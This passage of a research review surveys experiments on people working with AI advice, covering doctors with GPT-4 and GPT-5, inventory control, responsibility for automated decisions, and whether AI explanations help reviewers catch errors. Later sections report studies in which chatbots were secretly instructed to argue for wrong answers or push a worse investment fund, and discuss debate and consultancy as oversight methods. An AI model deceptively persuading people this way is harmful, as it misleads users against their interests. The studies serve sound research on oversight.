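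Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they tested none of these explanations. Later evidence counts somewhat against the idea that poor prompts were to blame. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two trials. Some doctors had pasted in the whole case and others had typed short queries, but neither approach was associated with higher scores.

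In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap by changing the workflow. They tested 70 doctors with the same kind of cases and scoring, and instructed a version of GPT-4 to act as a collaborator. One group could consult the AI from the start. The other group answered first, and the AI then gave its own analysis, pointed out where it differed from the doctor's and commented on both.

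This worked much better than just giving doctors a chatbot. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, but its score came from only 30 responses, so the trial could easily have missed a gap of a few points. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis leaned towards what the doctor had already written.

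A large gap reappeared with a newer model and harder cases. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, randomly assigned 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Doctors without the AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37% of cases, compared with 58% for doctors with it and 77% for GPT-5 alone.

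These doctors relied on the AI too little. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but they corrected only 85 of them. Of the 69 answers they initially had right, they changed just one to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. They may also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming. Before seeing GPT-5's suggestions they were right in 25% of cases, compared with 37% for the group that worked without it, though chance could explain some of this difference.

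In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 88% of the time.

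| Study | AI model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4, customised | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, with retrieval | 71% | 83% | 88% |

Counts from the skin disease study show why the doctors fell short of the AI. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). When the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor failed to switch to the right answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). The doctors resisted the AI's wrong answers at 1.8 times the rate they resisted its right ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But because there were 171 cases where only the AI had been right and 48 where only the doctor had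 been, that rate needed to be about 3.6 times as high for the doctors to match the AI.

The doctors also rated whether each citation supported the AI's answer. In these disputes, when they found at least one that did, the AI was right 121 times and the doctor 23 times. When they found none, the AI was right 50 times and the doctor 25 times. Checking the citations therefore helped show when the AI was more likely to be wrong, but even without a supporting citation, accepting its answer would have been right twice as often as keeping the doctor's. Apparent support could also mislead the doctors, who abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 disputes where a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

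These studies count right and wrong answers, or score a doctor's reasoning, without giving extra weight to the most dangerous mistakes. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) weighted errors by the harm they could do. In a trial from April 2026, 101 general physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had rated the possible actions in each case, and a severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one. Physicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than many AI systems alone.

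However, this trial also provides evidence against deferring entirely to the AI. Physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did in the same conversations, so they must have thought of useful things that it had missed. Combining both parties' suggestions is easier in a treatment plan than in deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture, where the answer is yes or no. The combined score was also calculated rather than observed, and nobody has shown that physicians would accept every recommendation.

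Training doctors to use AI might help, but the evidence is weak. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors with an AI scored 71% and those without it scored 43%. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that prior training contributed to this large difference. But all 60 doctors had been trained in AI, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, so comparing the two groups can't show what the training added.

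A hospital could also defer to the AI on only some cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team had tested an AI with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its answers too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI alone should read the cases on which it is confident, and that doctors should read the rest, with its help only when they are unsure. Nobody would then see the AI's confident mistakes, so the hospital would need to check a sample of the cases the AI read alone.

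Somebody also has to describe the case to the AI before anyone can accept its answer. In most of these trials, the researchers did this beforehand. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors questioned simulated patients aloud while an AI listened and offered suggestions. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 62% of consultations without the AI's help and 75% with it. The AI had only the information that the doctors' questions brought out, so an AI working alone would have had to interview the patients itself.

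### An experiment in which people improved on the AI's decisions

Outside medicine, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of people adding something to a language model's recommendations. In a classroom, 69 participants managed the stock of clothing products in a computer game that used real sales data from the retailer H&M. In each period, the player decides how many units to order. Every sale earns a profit, and every unsold unit costs money to store. Orders can take time to arrive, and some never do. The score is the total profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over, so a perfect score is 1, which no player could expect to reach.

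A standard formula recommends an order based on past demand and the promised delivery time. The language model receives this recommendation, the product description and the date, and can depart from the recommendation. Each participant played up to three games, each with a different arrangement.

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula | 0.376 |
| The language model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
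| A person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| The language model, with advice from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

The better single party scored 0.484 on average across the three games. People who revised the language model's recommendation scored about 10% higher, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They needed the final say for this, since people who could only advise the model did no better than the model alone.

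Participants in the "human alone" group also saw the formula's recommendation. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because many companies already work this way. The recommendation probably helped the participants, but the experiment had no unaided group, so it can't rule out that the formula sometimes misled them.

An average gain also doesn't prove that anyone working with the AI beat both the AI's score and the score they would have got alone. Weak players might have copied the AI while strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same game twice, so the researchers could not check this directly and instead compared the spread of scores in different groups. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less if they took the better of their own result and the AI's, but only 30% of people working with the AI score that low. Then at least 40% of people must have beaten both results by working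 with the AI. By this method, at least 60% of players did so in the first game, 30% in the second and 36% in the third.

These figures include lucky players as well as skilful ones, because someone who changed the AI's orders at random would sometimes beat its average score. The average gain per person is more informative, and it was statistically significant only in the first game. In the second game, where 70% of the "human alone" players scored no higher than the AI, the average gain was slightly negative.

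The players' orders suggest what they contributed. In the third game, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as on their way, so it recommended ordering too little. The language model sometimes made the same error, and players ordered more than it suggested in the later periods. Players also departed from its advice after sudden jumps in demand, and they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. These are averages across players, and the researchers did not measure how much profit each kind of change added.

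The experiment shows that a reviewer can improve on a language model's decisions, but it doesn't contradict the case for deference. On their own, the people were almost as good as the AI, so they needed much less discrimination than the doctors did to improve on its decisions. They also saw the results of each order before placing the next, so they had repeated chances to notice that the AI had misunderstood the situation, while the doctors got no such feedback as they answered their 16 exam questions.

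### Whether someone must be responsible

A company might keep a person in charge, even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate, so that somebody can answer for them. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this person often needs to know the AI's reasons.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. If the system decides alone, there may be nobody she can rightly blame. Its developers may have tested it carefully and had no way to foresee this decision. It might even be the least biased system anyone could have built. Baum and colleagues think someone should still be responsible, because April deserves to be able to hold someone to account and because people who can be blamed take more care.

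The company could have Herbert, a human resources manager, make the final decision. But a person is responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, which philosophers call the *epistemic condition*. If Herbert follows the system without knowing why it rejected April, he knows that he is rejecting her but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation that mentions her college and postcode might make him suspect discrimination.

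The argument is most persuasive when Herbert and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert puts April among the top three candidates and the system does not. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell which is true, and Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary. They also say the recommendation is pointless when he and the system agree, because he would have made the same decision without it.

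The second half of this dilemma is too strong. In the X-ray example, the doctor is right in 70% of all cases, but in 88% of those where the AI agrees (58 of 66). So the doctor can use agreement to tell which diagnoses are safer and which need another look, even if the AI never explains itself.

The first half of the argument depends on Herbert not knowing how accurate the system is. If he knew it had been right in most of their past disagreements, it would be reasonable to follow it. Baum and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but reply that the two may have equally good records and that records are hard to establish in areas such as hiring. This is a good reply for hiring, where nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have performed, but it is weaker for X-rays, where later tests can often show who was right. People therefore have the least need for reasons to settle disagreements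 in areas where the case for deference is strongest. But Herbert still couldn't learn from the system's good record whether he was discriminating against April, so that part of the argument still holds.

Keeping a person responsible for decisions can also lead to more errors. In the skin disease study, the physicians made 128 errors with the AI's help, while the AI alone would have made 92. If the same held in a clinic, having a doctor decide would mean about five more errors per hundred decisions. Some patients might prefer fewer errors and a guarantee of compensation. Baum and colleagues accept that it can be right to leave nobody directly responsible when full automation is much better, but they expect this only in a limited number of cases, such as those with extreme time pressure or very low stakes. The clinical trials suggest that cases where it is right could become more common.

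Human review would be hard to justify if the reviewer accepted nearly all of the AI's suggestions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time, and its first suggestion 61% of the time. They could see the list before deciding, so these figures don't show how often they would have reached the same diagnosis on their own.

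A reviewer can be meaningfully responsible for decisions even if they almost always agree with the system. Someone who accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 is exercising judgment if they would have rejected any of those 99 had it been bad. An organisation can test this by occasionally inserting cases with a known mistake and counting how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches almost none, or who has 20 seconds to read a page of reasons, can hardly know what they are approving. Holding this reviewer responsible gives April someone to blame, even though the system has in effect made the decision.

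A reviewer might also choose to defer because the AI has the better record. They would then be responsible for adopting that policy, much as a hospital is responsible for buying the system, but not for each decision in the way Baum and colleagues want. Fear of blame may encourage such deference, because a doctor who makes a mistake by following an approved system has an easier defence than one who makes a mistake by overruling it.

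### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

A patient usually can't check a diagnosis made by a doctor and an AI, so they have to decide whether to trust the process that produced it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a history of complementarity can help the patient decide.

They start from *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On their account, a doctor and an AI who work together in a fixed way can form such a process. A record of the pair being more accurate than either party alone is evidence that the process is reliable. The patient should also look for other evidence, such as whether the hospital trains its staff, monitors errors and checks that the process works for different groups of patients.

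Ferrario and colleagues themselves point out that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No pair can beat an AI that never makes a mistake, but a doctor who always defers to it is part of a perfectly reliable process. A poor doctor and a poor AI can do better together than either does alone and still be wrong much of the time.

This makes complementarity a rather indirect guide for the patient. A pair that is right 60% of the time has achieved complementarity if its members score 50% and 55% alone. Any patient would still prefer a pair that scores 96%, even if its AI scores 97% alone and the pair therefore lacks complementarity. The pair's own accuracy is better evidence of whether to believe the diagnosis. A record of complementarity mainly supports another claim that Ferrario and colleagues make, that the process would have been less reliable if either party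 had been left out. It is therefore a good reason to keep both. When a pair lacks such a record, as in most of the clinical trials, the same logic gives the patient no accuracy-based reason to prefer the pair to the AI alone. Hospitals can monitor errors and check results across groups of patients even when the AI decides by itself.

Ferrario and colleagues add that gains in accuracy should be worth the effort. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors spent more than ten minutes on each case with the AI. A hospital might accept that for a difficult diagnosis, but not for a tiny improvement on a routine one. The gains also have to last when the AI or its users change. If an update corrects the mistakes doctors had learned to catch, they could end up overruling mostly right answers, so the hospital would have to compare the pair with the new AI alone again.

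## Do machine-written reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Reading an AI's reasons can make a doctor more accurate in two ways. The doctor may get better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, or may just agree with the AI more often, which also raises accuracy if the AI is usually right. If an experiment reports only an improvement in accuracy, readers can't tell which happened. The difference matters most when the AI is wrong, because the doctor is there to catch those errors.

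### More agreement and better discrimination

Suppose each question has two possible answers and the AI is right on a share *A* of them. Let *r* be the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer ends up agreeing with, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer ends up agreeing with. These cover all cases, whereas *a* and *b* in the X-ray example covered only the disputed ones. The final decision is right when the reviewer agrees with a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so

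accuracy = *A* × *r* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *w*).

A hypothetical reviewer who sees only the AI's answers agrees with 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Persuasive explanations might raise both figures by 10 points, while informative ones might raise agreement with right answers by 5 points and lower agreement with wrong answers by 5.

| AI's accuracy | Answers only | Persuasive explanations | Informative explanations |
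|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 80% | 79% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| 30% | 59% | 55% | 64% |

The informative explanations add 5 points whatever the AI's accuracy. The persuasive ones change accuracy by 10 × (2*A* − 1) points, so they help when the AI is usually right and do harm when it is usually wrong. With an accurate AI, they can look slightly better than the informative ones. But an AI that is right 80% of the time overall may still be wrong most of the time on one kind of case, as the AI in the hotel experiment was on reviews with many exclamation marks.

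When the AI is right exactly half the time, people who agree with it more often, whether it is right or wrong, are no more or less accurate overall. Their accuracy changes only if they get better or worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Several of the experiments below had this design, which makes their accuracy results more informative than they first appear.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students for *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. The AI's explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, but lowered it where the AI was wrong. The loss on wrong answers would have to reach about 17 points to cancel the gain on right ones, because 0.27 × 17 is about the same as 0.73 × 6.3. A hospital's average accuracy could therefore rise while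 its doctors became worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

### Plain and persuasive explanations of the same prediction

If explanations raise agreement because they are written to persuade, more neutral wording might solve the problem. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* by varying the wording. Half of the 320 people they recruited online judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount, using census data such as age, education and marital status. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, using facts such as study time, absences and the parents' education.

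Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each task, one group of 40 saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. They kept only cases on which the model made the same prediction each time, so all four groups received the same advice. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty.

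Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete, which made it harder to skip.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), but only the neutral explanations raised it significantly above the level for the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive ones came close. Reliance was lower again with the extremely persuasive ones, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. Neutral wording is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, since a plain account of why the AI made its prediction was enough to increase agreement.

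The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI was right in about 70% of cases, so if explanations had raised agreement with its right and wrong answers equally, by 5 points, accuracy would have risen by only 2 points. With 80 people in each condition making 20 decisions each, the experiment could easily have missed a change that small.

Participants who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the two apart. Those who also saw explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis or the next two in advance, and they treat all three as exploratory. People who read extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to answer, even though the clock started only when the whole text was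 on the screen. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, but this difference could be due to chance.

Participants' confidence did not become a better guide to their accuracy either. This may reflect the task more than explanations in general. Participants saw the same table of facts as the AI and had no special knowledge of incomes or school results, so they rarely knew anything about a case that the AI didn't. Berman's more promising mechanism depends on the reviewer having such knowledge.

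### Screening entries to an innovation challenge

Reviewers with more knowledge of the subject took part in a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*). The 228 reviewers decided which of 48 real entries to a global health challenge should advance to the next round. They made 3,002 decisions, some unaided, some with only a recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale.

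*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, counts 72 of the evaluators as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community screeners. Some of their criteria were objective, meaning evaluators could check them against facts in the application, and others depended on personal judgment.

Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. When the AI gave a written rationale, they followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective ones. So the written reasons had the most influence where they were hardest to check. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

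Evaluators showed one sign of scrutinizing the AI's advice. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its recommendation were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they were shown its rationale. The rationale may have given them something specific to check. But evaluators who already disagreed with the AI may have looked more closely at what it had written, and it's impossible to tell from mouse clicks which explanation is right.

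This extra agreement did not improve the decisions. In the 2025 conference paper, Lane and colleagues report that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without it, but no better with a rationale than with the recommendation alone. Their agreement with the AI depended on how persuasive the text was and how consistent it was across criteria, but a text can have both qualities and still support the wrong recommendation.

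The researchers have since revised the paper, and the new version is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the revised analysis, recommendations improved decisions when given without a rationale but not when given with one. Evaluators who read a rationale were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, and they rejected more entries that an independent panel of experts would have advanced.

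"Better" here means closer to the panel's opinion. Nobody knows yet which of the 48 ideas will succeed, and a panel may make some of the same mistakes as the evaluators. Comparing recommendations with and without rationales is still fair, because the researchers held both to the same standard. The two versions of the paper differ on whether rationales were harmless or cancelled the benefit of the AI's advice, but rationales didn't help in either version.

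### Readers who can judge the reasons

Experts in the innovation challenge had no advantage, but their expertise was in running and judging such challenges, not necessarily in medicine or engineering. Doctors who diagnose skin disease have more relevant knowledge. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Duhaime and colleagues showed images of skin conditions to 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Some participants were given only an AI's diagnosis, while others were also given an explanation written by a language model or images of similar conditions.

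Lay people responded to the written explanations much as the medical students had. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the bare diagnosis did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% with the bare diagnosis. They often became more confident in either case. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT's institute for medical engineering (IMES), adds that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague explanation is hard to refute, and someone who doesn't know what a melanoma looks like can easily match the explanation to the picture.

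The physicians were much harder to mislead, but the explanations still didn't make them more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's diagnosis alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation as well, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

Campagner and colleagues suspected that this ability made pairs successful, but they could not measure it. Improving it could help a hospital that asks for a second opinion whenever a doctor is unsure, even if the doctor's own decisions get no better. Lay participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues did not improve in this way, which fits the idea that readers need some knowledge of the subject to benefit from an explanation.

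A confidence estimate can sometimes help people catch an AI's mistakes better than an explanation does. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. However, the differences between the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers wrote of a "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of their paper, but they revised it in August 2026 and now conclude that no kind of support works best for every task.

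Explanations may also help and harm the same reader at once. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation of how each feature had affected its answer. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer cases in which people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and placed more responsibility on it, and both were associated with more such cases. The researchers varied only the explanations and measured the rest with questionnaires, so they can't be sure that these attitudes caused the extra errors. If they did, an organisation might keep some of the benefit of explanations by reminding reviewers that the decision is theirs.

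### An AI that argues for the wrong answer

In all these experiments, the AI explained an answer it had given. Other researchers have instructed an AI to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Their experiments are relevant to honest assistants too, because an honest AI that has made a mistake also argues for a wrong answer, and the reviewer has the same task of noticing that the argument is bad.

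Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions on general knowledge, illusions and future events, and paid them for right answers. Some participants worked alone. The rest chatted during each question with a partner, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human partners earned a bonus for each success. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

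The researchers later repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and partly different questions. It had no new group of human persuaders.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a single decision with more money at stake. Participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and took 3%. Whatever the market does, the first fund is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units per period, and the second is better for anyone who invests more. For example, someone investing 45 units keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 in the first fund and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 in the second, before any gains or losses.

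Before choosing, some investors could send up to ten messages to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Without telling the investors, the researchers had instructed it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. Other investors chatted with a human participant who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

The last column of this table averages the two columns before it. It gives people's accuracy with an adviser who is right half the time, so it doesn't change when agreement rises equally for right and wrong advice.

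| Adviser | No adviser | Argues for the right answer | Argues for the wrong answer | Right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Paid human, quiz | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek v3, second quiz | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |
| Chatbot, investment | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 63.7% | 90.0% | 35.2% | 62.6% |
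| Human on commission, investment | 63.7% | 80.1% | 48.8% | 64.5% |

Both AIs were very persuasive. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The investment chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by 23.6 points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on which fund it argued for. It was just as influential when the researchers said that it belonged to the investor's bank and that the bank might profit from the choice. Human advisers also swayed people in both directions, but less. Those who worked in finance were somewhat more persuasive than the other advisers, but less persuasive than the chatbot.

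But none of the AIs made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With an AI that was right half the time, people did slightly worse than those who had no adviser. They did resist wrong arguments more than right ones, since most quiz takers still chose the right answer when Claude argued against it. But this came from what they already knew, because people who worked alone could tell right answers from wrong ones at least as well.

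An honest AI would be right more than half the time, so its persuasiveness would help. Suppose Claude had always argued for the answer it would have given itself, and had erred on random questions. The quiz takers' accuracy would then be 55.1% plus 27.3 points times Claude's own accuracy. They would gain from its arguments if it were right more than about 55% of the time. Between about 55% and 76%, they would also be more accurate than Claude, so the pair would achieve complementarity. Above that, Claude alone would do better. If it were right 90% of the time, quiz takers who read its arguments would be right only about 80% of the time.

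This calculation is optimistic, because people and AIs often make mistakes on the same questions. It also doesn't show that arguments are useful, since neither experiment had a group that saw only the AI's answer, and quiz takers might have gained as much from that alone.

The conversations give some clues about why people gave way. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human partners, and more often used words such as "completely" and "totally". These words statistically explained part of its advantage, although they may just accompany other features of its style. In the investment study, human advisers and the chatbot used similar arguments, such as comparing fees. The chatbot's arguments scored higher for persuasiveness, but the model that wrote them also did the scoring. If an AI can argue confidently and persuasively for both right and wrong answers,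 those qualities don't help a reader tell which answer is right.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) examined explanations that language models wrote for answers known to be wrong. The models often reframed the question or mentioned only the details that suited the answer, and both people and other models found the explanations convincing. The human judges often disagreed with one another, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how convincing the explanations were.

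A false explanation might even be more persuasive than a true one. The title of a paper by Danry and colleagues (2025) says that deceptive explanations by a language model led people to change their beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did, and Marusich and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive. This may be because a writer who doesn't have to stick to the facts can choose whatever sounds most plausible. In the quiz and the investment study, accuracy also changed more when the AI argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. But most people would have been right without advice, so the AI could mislead more people than it could correct.

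Liu and colleagues found that, over the ten questions, quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for the wrong answer, by about 1.6 points per question. They followed it almost as often as before when it argued for the right one. This is encouraging because it suggests they were getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Quiz takers paired with DeepSeek showed the same pattern. Human persuaders did not lose influence, whether they argued for right or wrong answers.

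A second finding suggests that people who catch an AI in one bad argument may well start to distrust its good ones too. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before, counting its right and wrong arguments together. Both analyses are exploratory, and ten questions are too few to show whether people would eventually learn to tell good arguments from bad ones.

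### Whether a chance to answer back makes a difference

Berman, and others who think that reasons add value, can reply that most of these experiments did not test their idea, because participants could not question the text they read. If a student's long hours of study seemed an odd reason to predict failure, participants couldn't ask what rule (the "warrant", in Toulmin's terms) linked the two. They also couldn't object that the rule didn't fit and see whether the AI kept its answer.

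This is a fair description of the experiments on incomes, school results, innovation entries and skin disease. Marusich and colleagues note that they tried to persuade participants only once on each case and that a more interactive approach might give different results. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4's rationales were plausible text that did not reveal how it had reached its recommendation. A reviewer who found a flaw in a rationale would not necessarily have learned anything about the recommendation.

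The reply is less convincing for the two experiments with live conversation. Quiz takers could write back to Claude, and investors could ask the chatbot to work out the fees on the amount they had invested. They could also have checked its answer with a few lines of arithmetic. About two thirds of the investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund still chose it. Being able to ask questions is therefore not enough to protect people from a bad argument.

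However, these conversations were very different from what Berman has in mind. In the quiz, they lasted only about two turns per question. More importantly, the AI had instructions to win. When the researchers asked the investment chatbot's model a neutral question about which fund was better, it chose correctly in 99% of 1,000 test cases. The chatbot could therefore identify the better fund, but it had to recommend the other one to about half of the investors. If an investor had raised a good objection, the chatbot would have given another argument for the same fund, whereas an honest assistant might have conceded the point. The reasons it gave also didn't have to be the basis of its recommendation.

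In the deliberation experiment by Ma and colleagues, the AI argued from a model's real weights and could change its opinion. Participants who deliberated with it accepted its right answers 21 points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 6 points for those who saw a recommendation with an explanation. This is the strongest evidence so far that arguing with an AI can help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than reading its explanation does.

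Yet deliberation may not have improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and may only have damaged that ability less. With an AI that was right half the time, people who deliberated were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. Rating every attribute before seeing the AI's view could also have protected those who deliberated from its mistakes, even without the argument that followed.

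To settle this, researchers would have to give every group the same AI, making its own mistakes rather than planted ones, and have everyone record a first answer. One group would then see only the AI's answer, another would also read its reasons, and a third could question those reasons and persuade the AI to withdraw its answer. The AI would have to argue only for answers it had reached itself. Comparing how often each group accepted the AI's right answers and its wrong ones would show whether the chance to argue helps people tell them apart or only changes how often they agree with the AI.

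## Do arguments on both sides help more than one side's case?

Suppose each investor whose chatbot promoted the worse fund in Greubel and colleagues' investment experiment had also heard from a second chatbot promoting the better one. To persuade the investor, the second chatbot would have had to show that the worse fund cost more. The investor would then only have had to follow the calculation, without having to think of doing it.

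This is the reasoning behind *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each AI's goal is to win, so it benefits from exposing the other's errors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They expected that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side would tend to win. Debate offers the judge little protection on questions where that is false, perhaps because the truth is complicated and the mistake is appealing.

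### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In the standard version, the researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers. Fabien Roger, who introduced this term in 2024, had in mind an AI trained to argue as convincingly as possible, but later experiments have mostly left out that training.

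*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy. Ordinary assistants are closest to open consultancy, because they defend answers they have reached themselves and are often right. A consultant that is wrong half the time is a much worse adviser, so debate can easily look good in comparison.

Suppose a judge thinks two answers are equally likely. Suppose also that hearing the case for the right answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 4, and hearing the case for the wrong answer halves those odds.

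| What the judge hears | Odds on the right answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the case for the right answer | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Only the case for the wrong answer | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Both cases | 2 to 1 | 67% |

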